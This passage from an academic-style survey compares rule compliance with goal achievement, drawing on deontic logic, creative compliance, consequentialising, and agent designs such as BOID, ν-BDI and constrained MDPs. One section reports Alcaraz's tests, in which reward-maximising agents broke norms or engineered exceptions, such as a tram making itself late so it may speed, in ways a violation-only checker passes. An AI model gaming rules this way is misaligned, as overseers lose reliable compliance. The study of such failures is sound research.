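This assumes that the courier always pays the fine. If the town catches her with probability q, the fine has to be above V(s − b)/q. For an ordinary parcel and a one-in-five chance of being caught, that is a fine above 1.25. *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems*, by Boella and van der Torre, defines an attacker as an agent that tries to profit from violating a norm, for example because nobody detects the violation, nobody punishes it, or the sanction is smaller than the profit. By this definition, traffic on the bypass can make a law-abiding courier an attacker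 even if her character stays the same.

If the town set an enormous penalty, she might not make the trip at all. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she misses the turning for the bypass and ends up on the school street by accident, and that this doesn't affect her chance of arriving on time. The bypass is then worth 0.70 − 0.02p, which is negative if p is above 35, so she does better by staying at the depot. Slavkovik and colleagues make a similar point with a more extreme example, in which a society executes people for walking on the grass and so disrupts the life that the norm was meant to help.

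In this example, any penalty between about 0.26 and 35 works, so the town has plenty of room for error, but it still needs a rough idea of the courier's alternatives to find that range. Side constraints don't completely avoid the problem either. If the courier may take only actions that are certain not to break the ban, she has to stay at the depot, so someone has to decide how much risk of an accidental violation is acceptable.

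A fixed penalty also can't guarantee a particular level of compliance. Suppose the town would accept each courier using the school street on one trip in ten. If every trip is identical to the original, with no wrong turnings, a courier will use the street every time if the penalty is below 0.25 and avoid it every time if the penalty is above 0.25. No penalty gives her a reason to use it on exactly one trip in ten.

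Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the same thing can happen when engineers train AI models with penalties. In their simplest example, the task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted answer is x = π/6. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c sin x instead:

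- If c is below 1, the answer is x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit.
- If c is above 1, the answer is x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is as large as it can be.
- If c is exactly 1, both of these answers are equally good.

No value of c gives π/6. If the penalty is small, the model still breaks the rule, and if it is large, the model keeps the rule by a wider margin than necessary and does worse at the task.

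This example depends on the shape of the two curves. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that for convex problems, which have a simpler shape, a penalty of the right size can lead to the best permitted answer. But someone still has to find that size. This took seven full training runs in one of their experiments, which required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero. A penalty that works for one task may also fail on another, as the courier's did when the traffic changed.

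When the penalty for breaking a rule is fixed, whether an agent breaks it depends on what the agent would gain. This is acceptable if the people who set the penalty don't mind some agents breaking the rule. For example, a city may be happy for drivers to stay longer in a parking space if they pay more. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and object to them only for non-negotiable requirements, for which they recommend methods that impose the limit itself.

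### The letter and the purpose of a rule

A courier can also keep the ban, deliver on time and still do what the town was trying to prevent. Suppose the town closed the school street to protect children, and the ban names only that street. The courier could drive down a lane behind the school, where the children come out. To count this as a failure, we need a third standard, which is whether the run serves the purpose of whoever made the rule:

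| What the courier does | Keeps the ban | Delivers by noon | Protects the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the bypass and meets no traffic. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She drives down the lane as the children come out. | Yes | Yes | No |
| She uses the school street on a Sunday, when the school is empty. | No | Yes | Yes |
| She uses the school street as the children arrive. | No | Yes | No |

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls the trick with the lane "creative compliance", which means keeping the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. She writes that taxpayers can also comply willingly, comply under protest, or refuse to comply.

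In one of her examples, the British government proposed charging value added tax on domestic fuel. Some institutions, including university residences, avoided the cost by selling their boilers to a separate company, though the boilers stayed in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business, and sold the institution hot water, which was not taxable.

More precise rules don't necessarily help. Some British financial firms paid part of their employees' salaries in shares, because national insurance contributions were not due on shares. The government then extended the contributions to anything traded on a recognised exchange, so firms began to pay in fine wine, which employees could also sell immediately for cash.

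Broader rules have their own difficulties. Under a 1985 act, one company was another's parent if it owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. A company that wanted to keep a subsidiary's debts out of its accounts could own exactly half the shares, let its bank own the rest, and have each side appoint half the directors. By giving its own directors two votes each and the bank's directors one, it controlled every decision without meeting either condition. Parliament replaced these conditions in 1989 with a general test of actual control. Companies responded by forming 50-50 joint ventures and claiming that neither owner was in control.

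British regulators could also override the detailed accounting rules if a company's accounts did not give a "true and fair view". McBarnet reports that by 2001 the responsible panel had never used this power against creative compliance. The panel risked losing in court, and companies could complain that such a broad principle left them uncertain about what the law required. When regulators explain how they will apply a principle, companies can treat the explanation as a new set of detailed rules to work around. McBarnet concludes that changing the law will not be enough unless people's attitude to it changes too.

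Her evidence comes from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and from individual schemes. They explain well how creative compliance works, but they don't measure how common it is. She also points out that a scheme's legality is only a claim until a court rules on it, so some creative compliance may turn out to be ordinary violation. *Constructing Compliance* raises the deeper problem that talk of keeping the letter but not the spirit of the rules assumes everyone involved agrees on what the rules require.

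Agents can also defeat a rule's purpose by deliberately making one of its exceptions apply to them. Alcaraz (2026) calls this "norm avoidance" in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. For example, more people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly so that they would be allowed outside to walk them. Someone who already had a dog, or who wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by using the same exception. To identify norm avoidance, we therefore need to know why the exception applied as well as whether it did.

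Alcaraz tested software agents on six small cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. It can leave on time and keep to the limit, or wait for more passengers, become late and then speed. In another, a car may drive on the pavement because the road is blocked, but it could also take a longer route that keeps the rule fully.

An agent that only maximised its reward behaved as Alcaraz thought it should in one case out of six. In three others it broke the norm outright. In the remaining two, the tram made itself late and the car used the pavement even though another route was available. A checker that looked only for violations would have passed both. Alcaraz built the cases to bring out these differences, so the score doesn't measure how often agents avoid norms in practice.

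A rule can also fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone follows it sincerely. *Making Law Effective* (Rangone, 2018) distinguishes compliance with a rule's terms from behaviour that achieves the rule's purpose. For instance, a rule may require financial advisers to disclose conflicts of interest, but investors sometimes take the disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more. Many organisations try to prevent corruption by requiring two people to handle a decision together, but Rangone cites research in which people working in pairs were more likely to act corruptly than people working alone.

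In these cases the rule is at fault. If children also cross the bypass, and the ban sends every courier that way, obeying the ban may put more children at risk. Punishing the couriers would be unfair and would not make the children safer, so the town has to change the rule. A courier who deliberately chose the lane behind the school, however, might deserve some of the blame.

People may also break the letter of a rule while claiming to serve its purpose, as the courier does on Sunday. *Creative Non-compliance* (2021) draws on interviews and focus groups from the British lockdown between April and August 2020. Participants worked out what they thought the restrictions were for, judged their own behaviour against those aims, and justified some violations as within the spirit of the law.

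The couriers were judging their own cases. A courier who wants to use the school street on Sunday has a reason to decide that the ban is only about schoolchildren. But the residents may have supported the ban to reduce noise, and the council may have agreed to it for both reasons. An observer checking the rule's purpose therefore needs evidence from the people who made the rule, and they may not have agreed on one purpose.

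## Whether rules can be rewritten as goals

The council closed the school street because it wanted children to arrive safely, so the ban came from a goal. The courier can also treat the ban as a goal by listing "stay off the school street" alongside "deliver the parcel by noon" and asking only whether she achieved everything on the list. If she can do this with any rule, then keeping rules is just one way of reaching goals, and norm compliance and outcome compliance differ only in name.

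Putting the ban on the courier's list of goals works up to a point. She achieves everything on the list in exactly the runs where she both keeps the rule and reaches her goal, and when she fails, she can check each entry to see whether she was late or broke the ban. But she can cross off the delivery if she stops caring about the parcel, whereas crossing off the ban would not make the street legal. Somebody therefore has to mark which entries she may delete, and the objection that rules are just goals still has some force if that mark is the only difference.

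### Norms that demand a result

Plenty of norms demand results. The distinction between how an agent acts and what it brings about therefore separates the ban from the delivery, but it doesn't separate norms from goals in general. French lawyers distinguish obligations of means from obligations of result, following the jurist René Demogue's work in the 1920s. A doctor usually has an obligation of means, so she must treat her patient with proper care but doesn't have to cure him. A carrier has an obligation of result, so driving carefully isn't enough if it fails to deliver the goods.

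The difference matters most when something goes wrong. To win a claim, a patient who is still ill has to show that the doctor was careless, while a customer whose parcel is missing only has to show that it never arrived. The carrier is then liable unless it can prove that the loss had an outside cause it could neither foresee nor prevent.

If the courier's contract obliges her to deliver by noon, it requires the same thing as her employer's goal. If she takes the bypass, gets lost and arrives late, she breaches the contract and misses the goal. Goals can also include how something is done. A mountaineer may want to climb Everest without bottled oxygen, and if she uses some on the way up, she misses her goal without breaking any rule.

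Deontic logicians distinguish what ought to be from what ought to be done. "There should be no vans outside the school at half past eight" describes a state of affairs without specifying who must bring it about. "Couriers must not drive past the school" forbids particular people from doing something. Van Berkel (2023) explains in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* that in most deontic logics, an obligation O p is about a state of affairs p. To include the agent, some logicians add an operator [i], where [i] p means "agent i sees to it that p".

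We could try to define what an agent ought to do as what ought to be the case about its actions, written O [i] p. John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) gives a counterexample. A gambler can keep her five dollars or bet them, and the bet will leave her with either ten dollars or nothing. In the best possible future, she bets and wins. If "ought to be" means "true in the best futures", it ought to be that she bets. But it doesn't follow that she ought to bet, because she can't control whether she wins.

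Saying that an agent ought to do something is not simply saying that some state ought to hold. This distinction still doesn't separate norms from goals, since norms and goals can both be about actions or states.

### Anderson's reduction

If content doesn't separate them, perhaps we can define norms in terms of goals. In 1958 the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson proposed a definition that Kowalski and Satoh set out in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*:

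O p = N(¬p → s)

N means "necessarily", and s stands for a sanction or, more abstractly, for the fact that a violation has occurred. A borrower is obliged to return her book by the 14th if, necessarily, s is true when she doesn't. This restates the rule as a fact about the world, so if we give her the goal of avoiding s, she has to return the book on time to reach it.

The definition captures much of the ordinary logic of obligation. For example, suppose the borrower were obliged both to return the book and not to return it. Then s would follow from both p and ¬p, so it would be true whatever she did. So if s is avoidable, her obligations never conflict.

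Real norms do conflict, however, as they did for the care robot that had to leave the room and hold a device at the same step. On Anderson's definition, s is then unavoidable. If s is true whatever happens, it is true if the robot doesn't sing and also true if it does, so the robot is obliged both to sing and to keep silent.

The cottage rules cause the same problem here as in standard deontic logic. The definition has only one s, so it can't represent a black fence as worse than a white one.

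Either way of reading s also causes a problem. If s is a fine, the definition is false of most rules, because a borrower is obliged to bring a book back even if the library forgets to record a late return. If s means that a violation has occurred, the definition is true but circular, because it explains what a norm is in terms of breaking one. On either reading, the obligation holds whether or not the borrower has the goal of avoiding s.

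### Obligation as the best way to satisfy goals

Kowalski and Satoh keep Anderson's basic idea but give each rule its own sanction. Their framework has four parts:

- P contains the agent's beliefs about how the world works.
- G contains its goals, all of which must come out true.
- A contains the assumptions it may add, including its possible actions.
- The relation < ranks the resulting models, which are complete descriptions of how things could turn out.

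Kowalski and Satoh give the most developed version of the claim that rules are goals. In their account, the agent looks for assumptions that make every goal true and lead to a best model, meaning that no other model in which every goal is true is better. An obligation O p follows if p is true in all the best models. The set of goals, G, can include personal goals, the dictates of an authority and physical constraints, all of which get the same formal treatment.

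Since every sentence in G must come out true, the designer has to rewrite a rule that people can break. "Don't build a fence" becomes "there is no fence, or the owner pays a penalty". Kowalski and Satoh use this method for a rule against killing combined with a rule that any killing must be gentle. The two cottage rules have the same structure:

| Situation | Penalty for having a fence | Severe penalty for the wrong colour |
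|---|---|---|
| No fence | No | No |
| White fence | Yes | No |
| Fence of another colour | Yes | Yes |

These penalties rank the three situations as the rules require. If the owner has already built a fence, we add that fact to P. She is then obliged to make it white, and she still incurs the ordinary penalty for breaking the first rule. The method also handles conflicts between obligations. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man in occupied France must join the resistance and must also stay with his mother. He can avoid only one of the two sanctions, so he is obliged to do one or the other, but not either one in particular.

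But the definition makes too many things obligatory. Once the fence exists, "there is a fence" is true in all the best models, so the fence is obligatory. Kowalski and Satoh find the same result in a case where an agent should help a man who has been robbed. The definition implies that the man ought to have been robbed, which they admit is unintuitive. They reply that nobody has to make true what is already true, and that we should ask how an agent can satisfy its goals instead of which obligations follow. That answer is reasonable for an agent deciding what to do next, but it is less helpful to an inspector who wants to know whether the owner should take the fence down.

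The definition also turns mere preferences into obligations. Another of their examples is a map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours, and it is desirable to use as few colours as possible. If the map has three countries in a row, the two outer countries have the same colour in all the best models. The definition therefore obliges the mapmaker to colour them alike, even though a map in three colours breaks no rule.

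The result also depends on whose ranking we use. Kowalski and Satoh rewrite a library's rule on overdue books so that a reader who keeps one is liable to a fine. They say that whether returning the book is preferable "depends on the agent and the circumstances." If a rich reader would rather pay and we use her ranking, she has no obligation to return the book. To avoid this, we have to use the library's ranking, but then the norm is part of the ranking, so the rewrite hasn't eliminated it.

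The Sanskrit philosopher Maṇḍana tried to reduce obligations to means and ends more directly. His theory, which Van Berkel formalises, holds that to call an act obligatory is to say that it is a means to some end. This theory has the same difficulty with a reader who doesn't want the end.

### Side constraints and the goal of fewer violations

Suppose we add the rule to the courier's goals and give it enormous weight. She now wants above all that couriers use the school street as rarely as possible. She sees two colleagues about to turn into it and can stop them only by driving in first and blocking the road. Doing so would serve her new goal, since one violation is better than two, but it would still break the ban.

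In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimise the total number of rights violations rather than to maximise happiness. If killing one innocent person would stop somebody else from killing two, this theory requires the killing. Nozick thought that rights are instead side constraints, which limit what we may do even when our goal is to protect rights. His reason was the Kantian principle that nobody may use a person for other people's ends without that person's consent.

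A traffic ban doesn't need such a grand justification to work the same way. A court that fined the courier would not normally cancel the fine just because she had kept two other vans out.

We could make the goal more specific, so that each courier minimises only her own violations. She would then leave her colleagues alone. But suppose she is behind with her deliveries on Monday. She knows that if she takes the bypass that day, she will still be behind on Tuesday and will give in and use the school street on both Tuesday and Wednesday. If she uses the school street on Monday, she will catch up and obey the ban for the rest of the week. Breaking the ban on Monday therefore leaves her with one violation instead of two.

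| Standard | Should she use the street to stop two colleagues? | Should she use it today to stop herself using it twice later? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise everyone's violations | Yes | Yes |
| Minimise her own violations | No | Yes |
| Minimise her own violations at the present moment | No | No |
| Treat the ban as a side constraint | No | No |

Philosophers disagree about the last column. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) considers an agent who can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five, and argues that constraints must be relative to times as well as to agents. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* argues instead that we must violate a few rights now if this is the only way to stop ourselves from violating more later, provided the later ones are at least as stringent.

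The courier could take the bypass on all three days, so her case is less balanced than it looks. She plans as if she were certain to break the ban on Tuesday and Wednesday, although she will be free to keep it on both days. An official judging Monday's trip doesn't have to accept that forecast as an excuse for breaking the ban on Monday.

### Ranking outcomes for each agent and time

The third and fourth rows of the table give the same answers, so a goal seems able to reproduce a side constraint if we define it narrowly enough. Philosophers call this strategy consequentialising, because it turns a theory about duties into one on which agents should bring about the highest-ranked outcome. James Dreier's method, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*, is to take whatever features of an action are relevant under a theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids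 breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes priority over everything else.

The ranking then has to differ from one agent to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A bystander should prefer one broken promise to two, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. Douglas Portmore, one of the main defenders of this approach, argues that such rankings account for our duties better than side constraints do.

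For the courier, we can rank the outcomes for agent i at time t in two stages:

1. An outcome ranks higher if i commits fewer violations at t.
2. If two outcomes tie on this, the one that better serves i's goals ranks higher.

On Monday, taking the school street would be a present violation and taking the bypass would not, so the bypass ranks higher whatever she will do on Tuesday. In general, if the agent has at least one option that is certain to be lawful, every top-ranked option is lawful, and in the second stage she picks the one that best serves her goals. An agent that treats the rule as a side constraint makes the same choice.

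The two-stage form avoids a problem with a cruder version. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes this version, in which each agent gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. If we add these values up, two lies are no worse than one, so the total gives a liar no reason to tell one lie rather than two.

Consequentialisers have different reasons for rewriting rules as goals. Some find it compelling to aim at the best outcome but want a version of this idea that doesn't permit killing innocent people. Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to moral rules when agents are uncertain about the facts, which is easier once the rules take the form of a ranking. Dreier draws the most radical conclusion, that a theory of duties and its consequentialised counterpart differ only in notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are two ways of writing the same temperature.

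If Dreier is right, the translation should also work in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that we can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. We can likewise rewrite the courier's goal as a duty to do whatever gives her the best chance of delivering by noon. Goals therefore aren't more fundamental just because rules can be translated into them.

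### Brown's limits

Brown argues that some theories can't be consequentialised at all. He describes a moral theory by listing, for each agent i and each set A of available outcomes, the subset R_i(A) that the agent may choose. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes for which R_i(A) always consists of the top-ranked members of A. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

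- **Agent neutrality:** R_i(A) = R_j(A), so any two agents with the same options may choose the same outcomes.
- **No moral dilemmas:** R_i(A) is never empty.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is not when both are available, y is never permissible when x is available.

Side constraints violate the first condition. Suppose two couriers, Ann and Ben, are each forbidden to use the school street. In one outcome only Ann uses it, and in another only Ben does. If Ann is choosing between these outcomes, she may choose only the second, whereas Ben may choose only the first. A single ranking can't account for both choices, because it would have to place each outcome above the other.

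An obvious reply is to rank pairs of an outcome and an agent, as Portmore and others in effect do. Brown objects that many rankings then fit the theory equally well, because comparisons between Ann's pairs and Ben's never affect what either may do. So there is no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. This is a serious objection to versions of consequentialism that require one, but it matters less for whether Ann can treat her rules as goals, since she needs only some ranking that works for her.

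The other two conditions still apply to a single agent at a single time. Absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition, because an agent may have no option that avoids all of them. The two-stage ranking would then select the option with the fewest present violations, while the rules forbid every option. Some philosophers suggest a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option loses to another. Brown excludes this by requiring rankings to be transitive. He and Dreier also both find moral dilemmas implausible. But conflicts between legal or institutional norms are not implausible, because two authorities can easily issue incompatible orders, as the care robot's doctor and family did.

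Brown's example for the third condition is a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. An outcome worth 80 is permissible when the other options are worth 100 and 60. If we replace the 60 with 120, the threshold rises to 96 and the 80 becomes impermissible. The 100 is permissible in both cases.

Some everyday rules cannot be rewritten as a fixed ranking of outcomes. Suppose a company forbids staff from booking the most expensive hotel available. If the available hotels cost £100 and £150, an employee may book only the cheaper one. If a third hotel at £200 also has a room, she may book either of the first two. A fixed ranking would have to put the £150 hotel below the £100 one in the first case and level with it in the second.

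We could avoid this by counting "a £150 room when it was the most expensive" and "a £150 room when it wasn't" as different outcomes. Brown thinks that making value depend on the available options faces the same problem as making it depend on the agent. For a single employee, though, the method seems to work, but the outcomes have to include every fact that the rule mentions, and we can't rank them without first consulting the rule.

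### When the verdicts match but the reasons differ

A ranking that reproduces every verdict may still give the wrong explanation. The consequentialiser says that Abe may not break his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. W. D. Ross and others argued that if a broken promise is a bad outcome, this is because breaking promises is wrong. Ross would therefore use the wrongness of breaking the promise to explain why Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it.

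Christopher Howard raises a related objection with a case where the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. An agent-relative ranking seems to forbid the killing because you should prefer to avoid being a killer, but Howard thinks the reason lies in the value of the person you would kill. Defenders of consequentialising reply that your duty to respect that person explains why you should prefer not to kill, and that this preference in turn explains why killing is wrong. The reply shows that a ranking can fit with the right reason, but the ranking doesn't contain that reason. We have to add the victim's value to explain why the outcomes are ranked as they are.

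Dreier would say that nothing is missing, because two theories that agree in every possible case agree on everything that matters about what to do. This is nearly right for someone checking past runs, but less satisfactory for someone who has to revise the rules. Suppose one courier's goal is to keep whatever rules are in force, and another's is to stay off the school street. Their rankings agree on every trip while the ban lasts. If the council lifts the ban, the first courier can use the street the next day, but the second will go on taking the bypass.

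### Which differences remain

Some of the contrasts between rules and goals depend only on how we represent them. Both can concern actions or results. When at least one option follows the rule, we can represent the rule as a limit on the options or as the first stage of a ranking without changing what the agent chooses. We can also write exceptions in different ways. Portmore points out in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* that a side constraint can be absolute and still forbid only a very specific type of act. A ban on using the school street "except in an emergency" is an absolute ban on using it when there is no emergency. Someone else might weigh the ban against the emergency and reach the same verdict every time.

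Norms and goals also differ in ways that don't depend on notation. A norm applies to a particular agent at a particular time. The employer's goal usually doesn't, because he is satisfied if another courier delivers the parcel. A goal that replaces the ban has to refer to the courier and the present moment, which is unnecessary for most goals.

Norms can also forbid every available option, but a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top. An agent that follows the ranking can then choose the least serious violation, but someone still has to record that it was a violation.

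The same goes for second choices. "Visit John ⊙ visit parents" and "cause no damage ⊙ compensate" have the same form, but Alice does nothing wrong by visiting her parents instead, whereas a driver who dents a car and pays for it has still broken a norm. An observer cannot tell from the order of the items alone which kind of chain it is.

The largest difference is in what can change each verdict. Suppose the courier uses the school street and delivers on time:

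| Change before the trip | Has she violated a norm? | Has she reached her goals if they include only the delivery? | Has she reached them if they also include "stay off the school street"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| The council lifts the ban. | No | Yes | No |
| She deletes "stay off the school street" from her goals. | Yes | Yes | Yes, because only the delivery is left. |

Rewriting the goal as "keep whatever rules are in force" corrects the second row, because she then reaches all her goals once the council lifts the ban. It can't correct the third row, because she can delete the goal however she words it, and using the street would still be a violation.

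## How agents are built to weigh rules against goals

An agent can delete a rule that is only an entry on its list of goals. A designer who wants the rule to last can instead build it into the environment, the agent's motives, its choice of plan, its training objective, or a separate program that checks each action. These designs differ in how reliably the agent keeps its rules and how often it reaches its goals.

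### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimentation puts the rule into the environment by making forbidden actions impossible. Enforcement leaves agents able to break the rule but sanctions them if they do. Suppose a university lets each student print 100 pages a month. Under regimentation, the printer stops after page 100. Under enforcement, the student can print page 101, but the university then suspends her account for a week.

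Regimentation guarantees that nobody exceeds the limit, whatever they want or believe, but it doesn't guarantee that agents reach their goals. A student who has to hand in a 120-page thesis tomorrow can't print it, even if she is willing to break the rule. Regimentation also suits prohibitions better than obligations. For example, a printer can stop at page 100, but it can't make students collect their pages by Friday.

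Enforcement guarantees neither norm compliance nor outcome compliance. As with the courier, whether the student keeps to the limit depends on the sanction, her chance of being caught and her alternatives. She can still print her thesis and accept the suspension. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2017) describes norms with sanctions as a common way to control agents without limiting their autonomy.

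They also study how to revise the norms, by relaxing or strengthening them, so that the whole system is more likely to behave as its designers want. The university could relax the limit to 150 pages if most of the students who exceed it are printing theses, or strengthen it to 80 if it keeps running out of paper. It has better evidence for this decision if it enforces the limit than if the printer stops at page 100, because it can see what students did with the extra pages and not only that they asked for more.

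### The BOID architecture

Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues introduced the BOID architecture in 2001, which builds norms into the agent. The letters stand for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a set of if-then rules for each. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues describe how such an agent reasons. It starts from a set of facts, applies every rule whose conditions those facts meet, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. A planner then schedules the resulting actions. If the conclusions of two rules conflict, the agent applies the rule with the higher priority.

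The designer can set these priorities by ordering the four attitudes. Suppose a student has a library book due on Saturday. She has an obligation to return it, an intention she formed last week to visit her sister, and a desire to go to the beach. She believes she has time for only one of these.

| Order of priority | What she does | Returns the book on time |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires | Returns the book | Yes |
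| Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Visits her sister | No |
| Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations | Visits her sister | No |
| Beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions | Goes to the beach | No |

These orders define agent types. An agent is realistic if its beliefs come first, as they do in all four versions of the student. It is social if its obligations override its desires, as in the top two rows, and selfish if its desires override its obligations, as in the bottom two. The student in the second row is social but still breaks the library's rule, because her earlier intention overrides her obligation. "Social" is therefore weaker here than in the account of Alice's social intentions, which excluded anything she knew to be forbidden.

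An agent that ranks obligations just after beliefs won't adopt a goal if it can see that the goal conflicts with an obligation. It may have to give up everything it wants, so the design doesn't guarantee that it reaches any goal. The design doesn't guarantee norm compliance either, and Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo show why this makes the notion of an agent type problematic.

Governatori and Rotolo argue that even an agent designed to give up its goals for the sake of its norms can break a norm because of the situation it is in. They prove that it can sometimes comply only by preventing that situation, so it has to change its plans beforehand. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) summarises their argument.

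Suppose the student finds out on Saturday morning that the library is closed at weekends. Putting obligations first no longer helps her, because she can't return the book on time. She should have returned it on Friday. Her type determines how she resolves a conflict between her attitudes, but whether she complies also depends on how far ahead she plans.

A single order is also rather crude, because someone may let tax law override her desires but not let the ban on eating in the reading room do so. The designer can give individual rules their own priorities, but then we can predict less about what an agent will do from knowing that it is "social". Meneguzzi and colleagues note that BOID has few robust implementations and that designers find it difficult to understand how large sets of rules will interact.

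### Choosing among plans

Most practical BDI agents choose from a library of plans rather than working out their actions from scratch. Each plan specifies what triggers it, when it applies and which steps it contains. Norms can influence which plan the agent chooses. A system by Meneguzzi and Luck suppressed plans that would violate a prohibition, but its norms could cover only very specific versions of a plan or every version of it.

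The ν-BDI architecture (the Greek letter nu makes it sound like "new BDI") is more selective. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, designed it to check each way of filling in a plan's details. The later paper by Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrates this with a flood in a region with five numbered areas. Area 1 contains high-risk buildings, such as hospitals, and the agent has this plan:

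1. Isolate area 1.
2. Evacuate everyone from it to area Y.
3. Deploy emergency services to it from area Z.

Neither Y nor Z may be a high-risk area, and Z must have a higher number than Y, which leaves six versions of the plan. The first of two norms forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. The second norm requires the agent to send emergency services from a nearby area, which here means area 2, 3 or 4.

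| Version | Evacuate to | Deploy from | Avoids the unsafe area | Deploys from nearby | Norm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | No | No | −2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| E | 3 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| F | 4 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |

The norm score is the number of norms the agent fulfils minus the number it violates. Version D is the only one that keeps both norms. If the agent had discarded the whole plan because some versions break a norm, it would have lost version D too.

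The agent simulates each version before adopting one. The ban on using area 2 takes effect only after the first step, so an agent that checked only the norms in force at the start would miss it. The simulation assumes that every action succeeds, so version D may still break a norm or miss its goal if the road to area 3 floods during the evacuation.

Norm scores are only part of the choice. ν-BDI selects the plan with the highest utility:

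utility = base utility + (fulfilments × w) − (violations × v)

The base utility is the value of the goals the plan achieves, w is the weight of each fulfilment, and v is the weight of each violation. Suppose w and v are both 1. Area 2 is closer and the evacuation would finish sooner, so version A has a base utility of 5 and version D has 2. Version A's utility is then 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 and version D's is 2 + 2 = 4, so the agent chooses version A and sends people to the unsafe area. If v is 3, version A's utility falls to 3 and the agent chooses version D.

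The agent prefers D to A only if the weight of a violation is above 2. If the base utility of version A rises to 8, the weight has to be above 5. A fixed penalty has the same weakness. Rewarding fulfilments creates another problem, because an agent could raise its score by triggering extra obligations just to fulfil them.

Meneguzzi and colleagues show how to make the agent stricter by setting both the base utility and the fulfilment weight to 0. Any plan with a negative utility then violates a norm, and the agent can discard it. But an agent that discards these plans can't break a norm even when that is the only way to reach its goal. The researchers suggest limiting the number of violations as a less strict alternative.

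*Nu-BDI* describes how an agent can allow violations selectively and incrementally when it couldn't otherwise achieve its goal. Suppose areas 3 and 4 have no room for evacuees, so only versions A, B and C remain. An agent that allows no violations leaves everyone in area 1. An agent that allows them one at a time first looks for a plan with no violations and finds none. It then looks for plans with one, finds A and B, and doesn't need to consider C, which has two.

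If the agent's actions succeed, this procedure reaches the goal with as few violations as possible whenever the library contains a plan that can reach it. But it gives every goal priority over every norm. Unless the designer sets a limit, an agent would break a serious norm to reach a trivial goal if it had no other way. Counting violations also treats them all as equally bad, although evacuating people to an unsafe area is presumably worse than sending an ambulance from area 5.

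A ν-BDI agent is also limited to the plans in its library. *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms* starts from a planning problem instead. Its method considers the longer-term consequences of satisfying a goal or complying with a norm, and identifies conflicts among goals, among norms, and between the two. It then turns the properties of the best plans into arguments. For example, an argument for version D might be that it keeps both norms, and an argument for version A might be that it gets people out sooner.

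### Constrained Markov decision processes

Many agents have no library of plans. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from rewards and punishments which action to take in each state. Researchers usually describe its environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

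A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for violating a norm and keeps it separate from the reward. The aim is to find the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the limit on cost. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. E is the average over all runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

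Because the limit applies to this average, the agent can satisfy it and still break the norm in some runs. Suppose a warehouse robot must stay out of a walkway reserved for staff. If it takes a shortcut through the walkway, it delivers on time with probability 0.90. If it goes the long way round, the probability is 0.60. Each delivery on time earns a reward of 1, each use of the walkway costs 1, and we ignore discounting. If the limit is 0.05, the best policy is to choose at random and take the shortcut 5% of the time:

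| Policy | Delivers on time | Keeps the norm | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut 5% of the time | 0.615 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Always go the long way | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

The middle policy satisfies the limit exactly, but in 1,000 runs the robot will use the walkway about 50 times, violating the norm each time. Joint success is also less likely than if the robot always went the long way, because the robot replaces some lawful attempts with unlawful ones.

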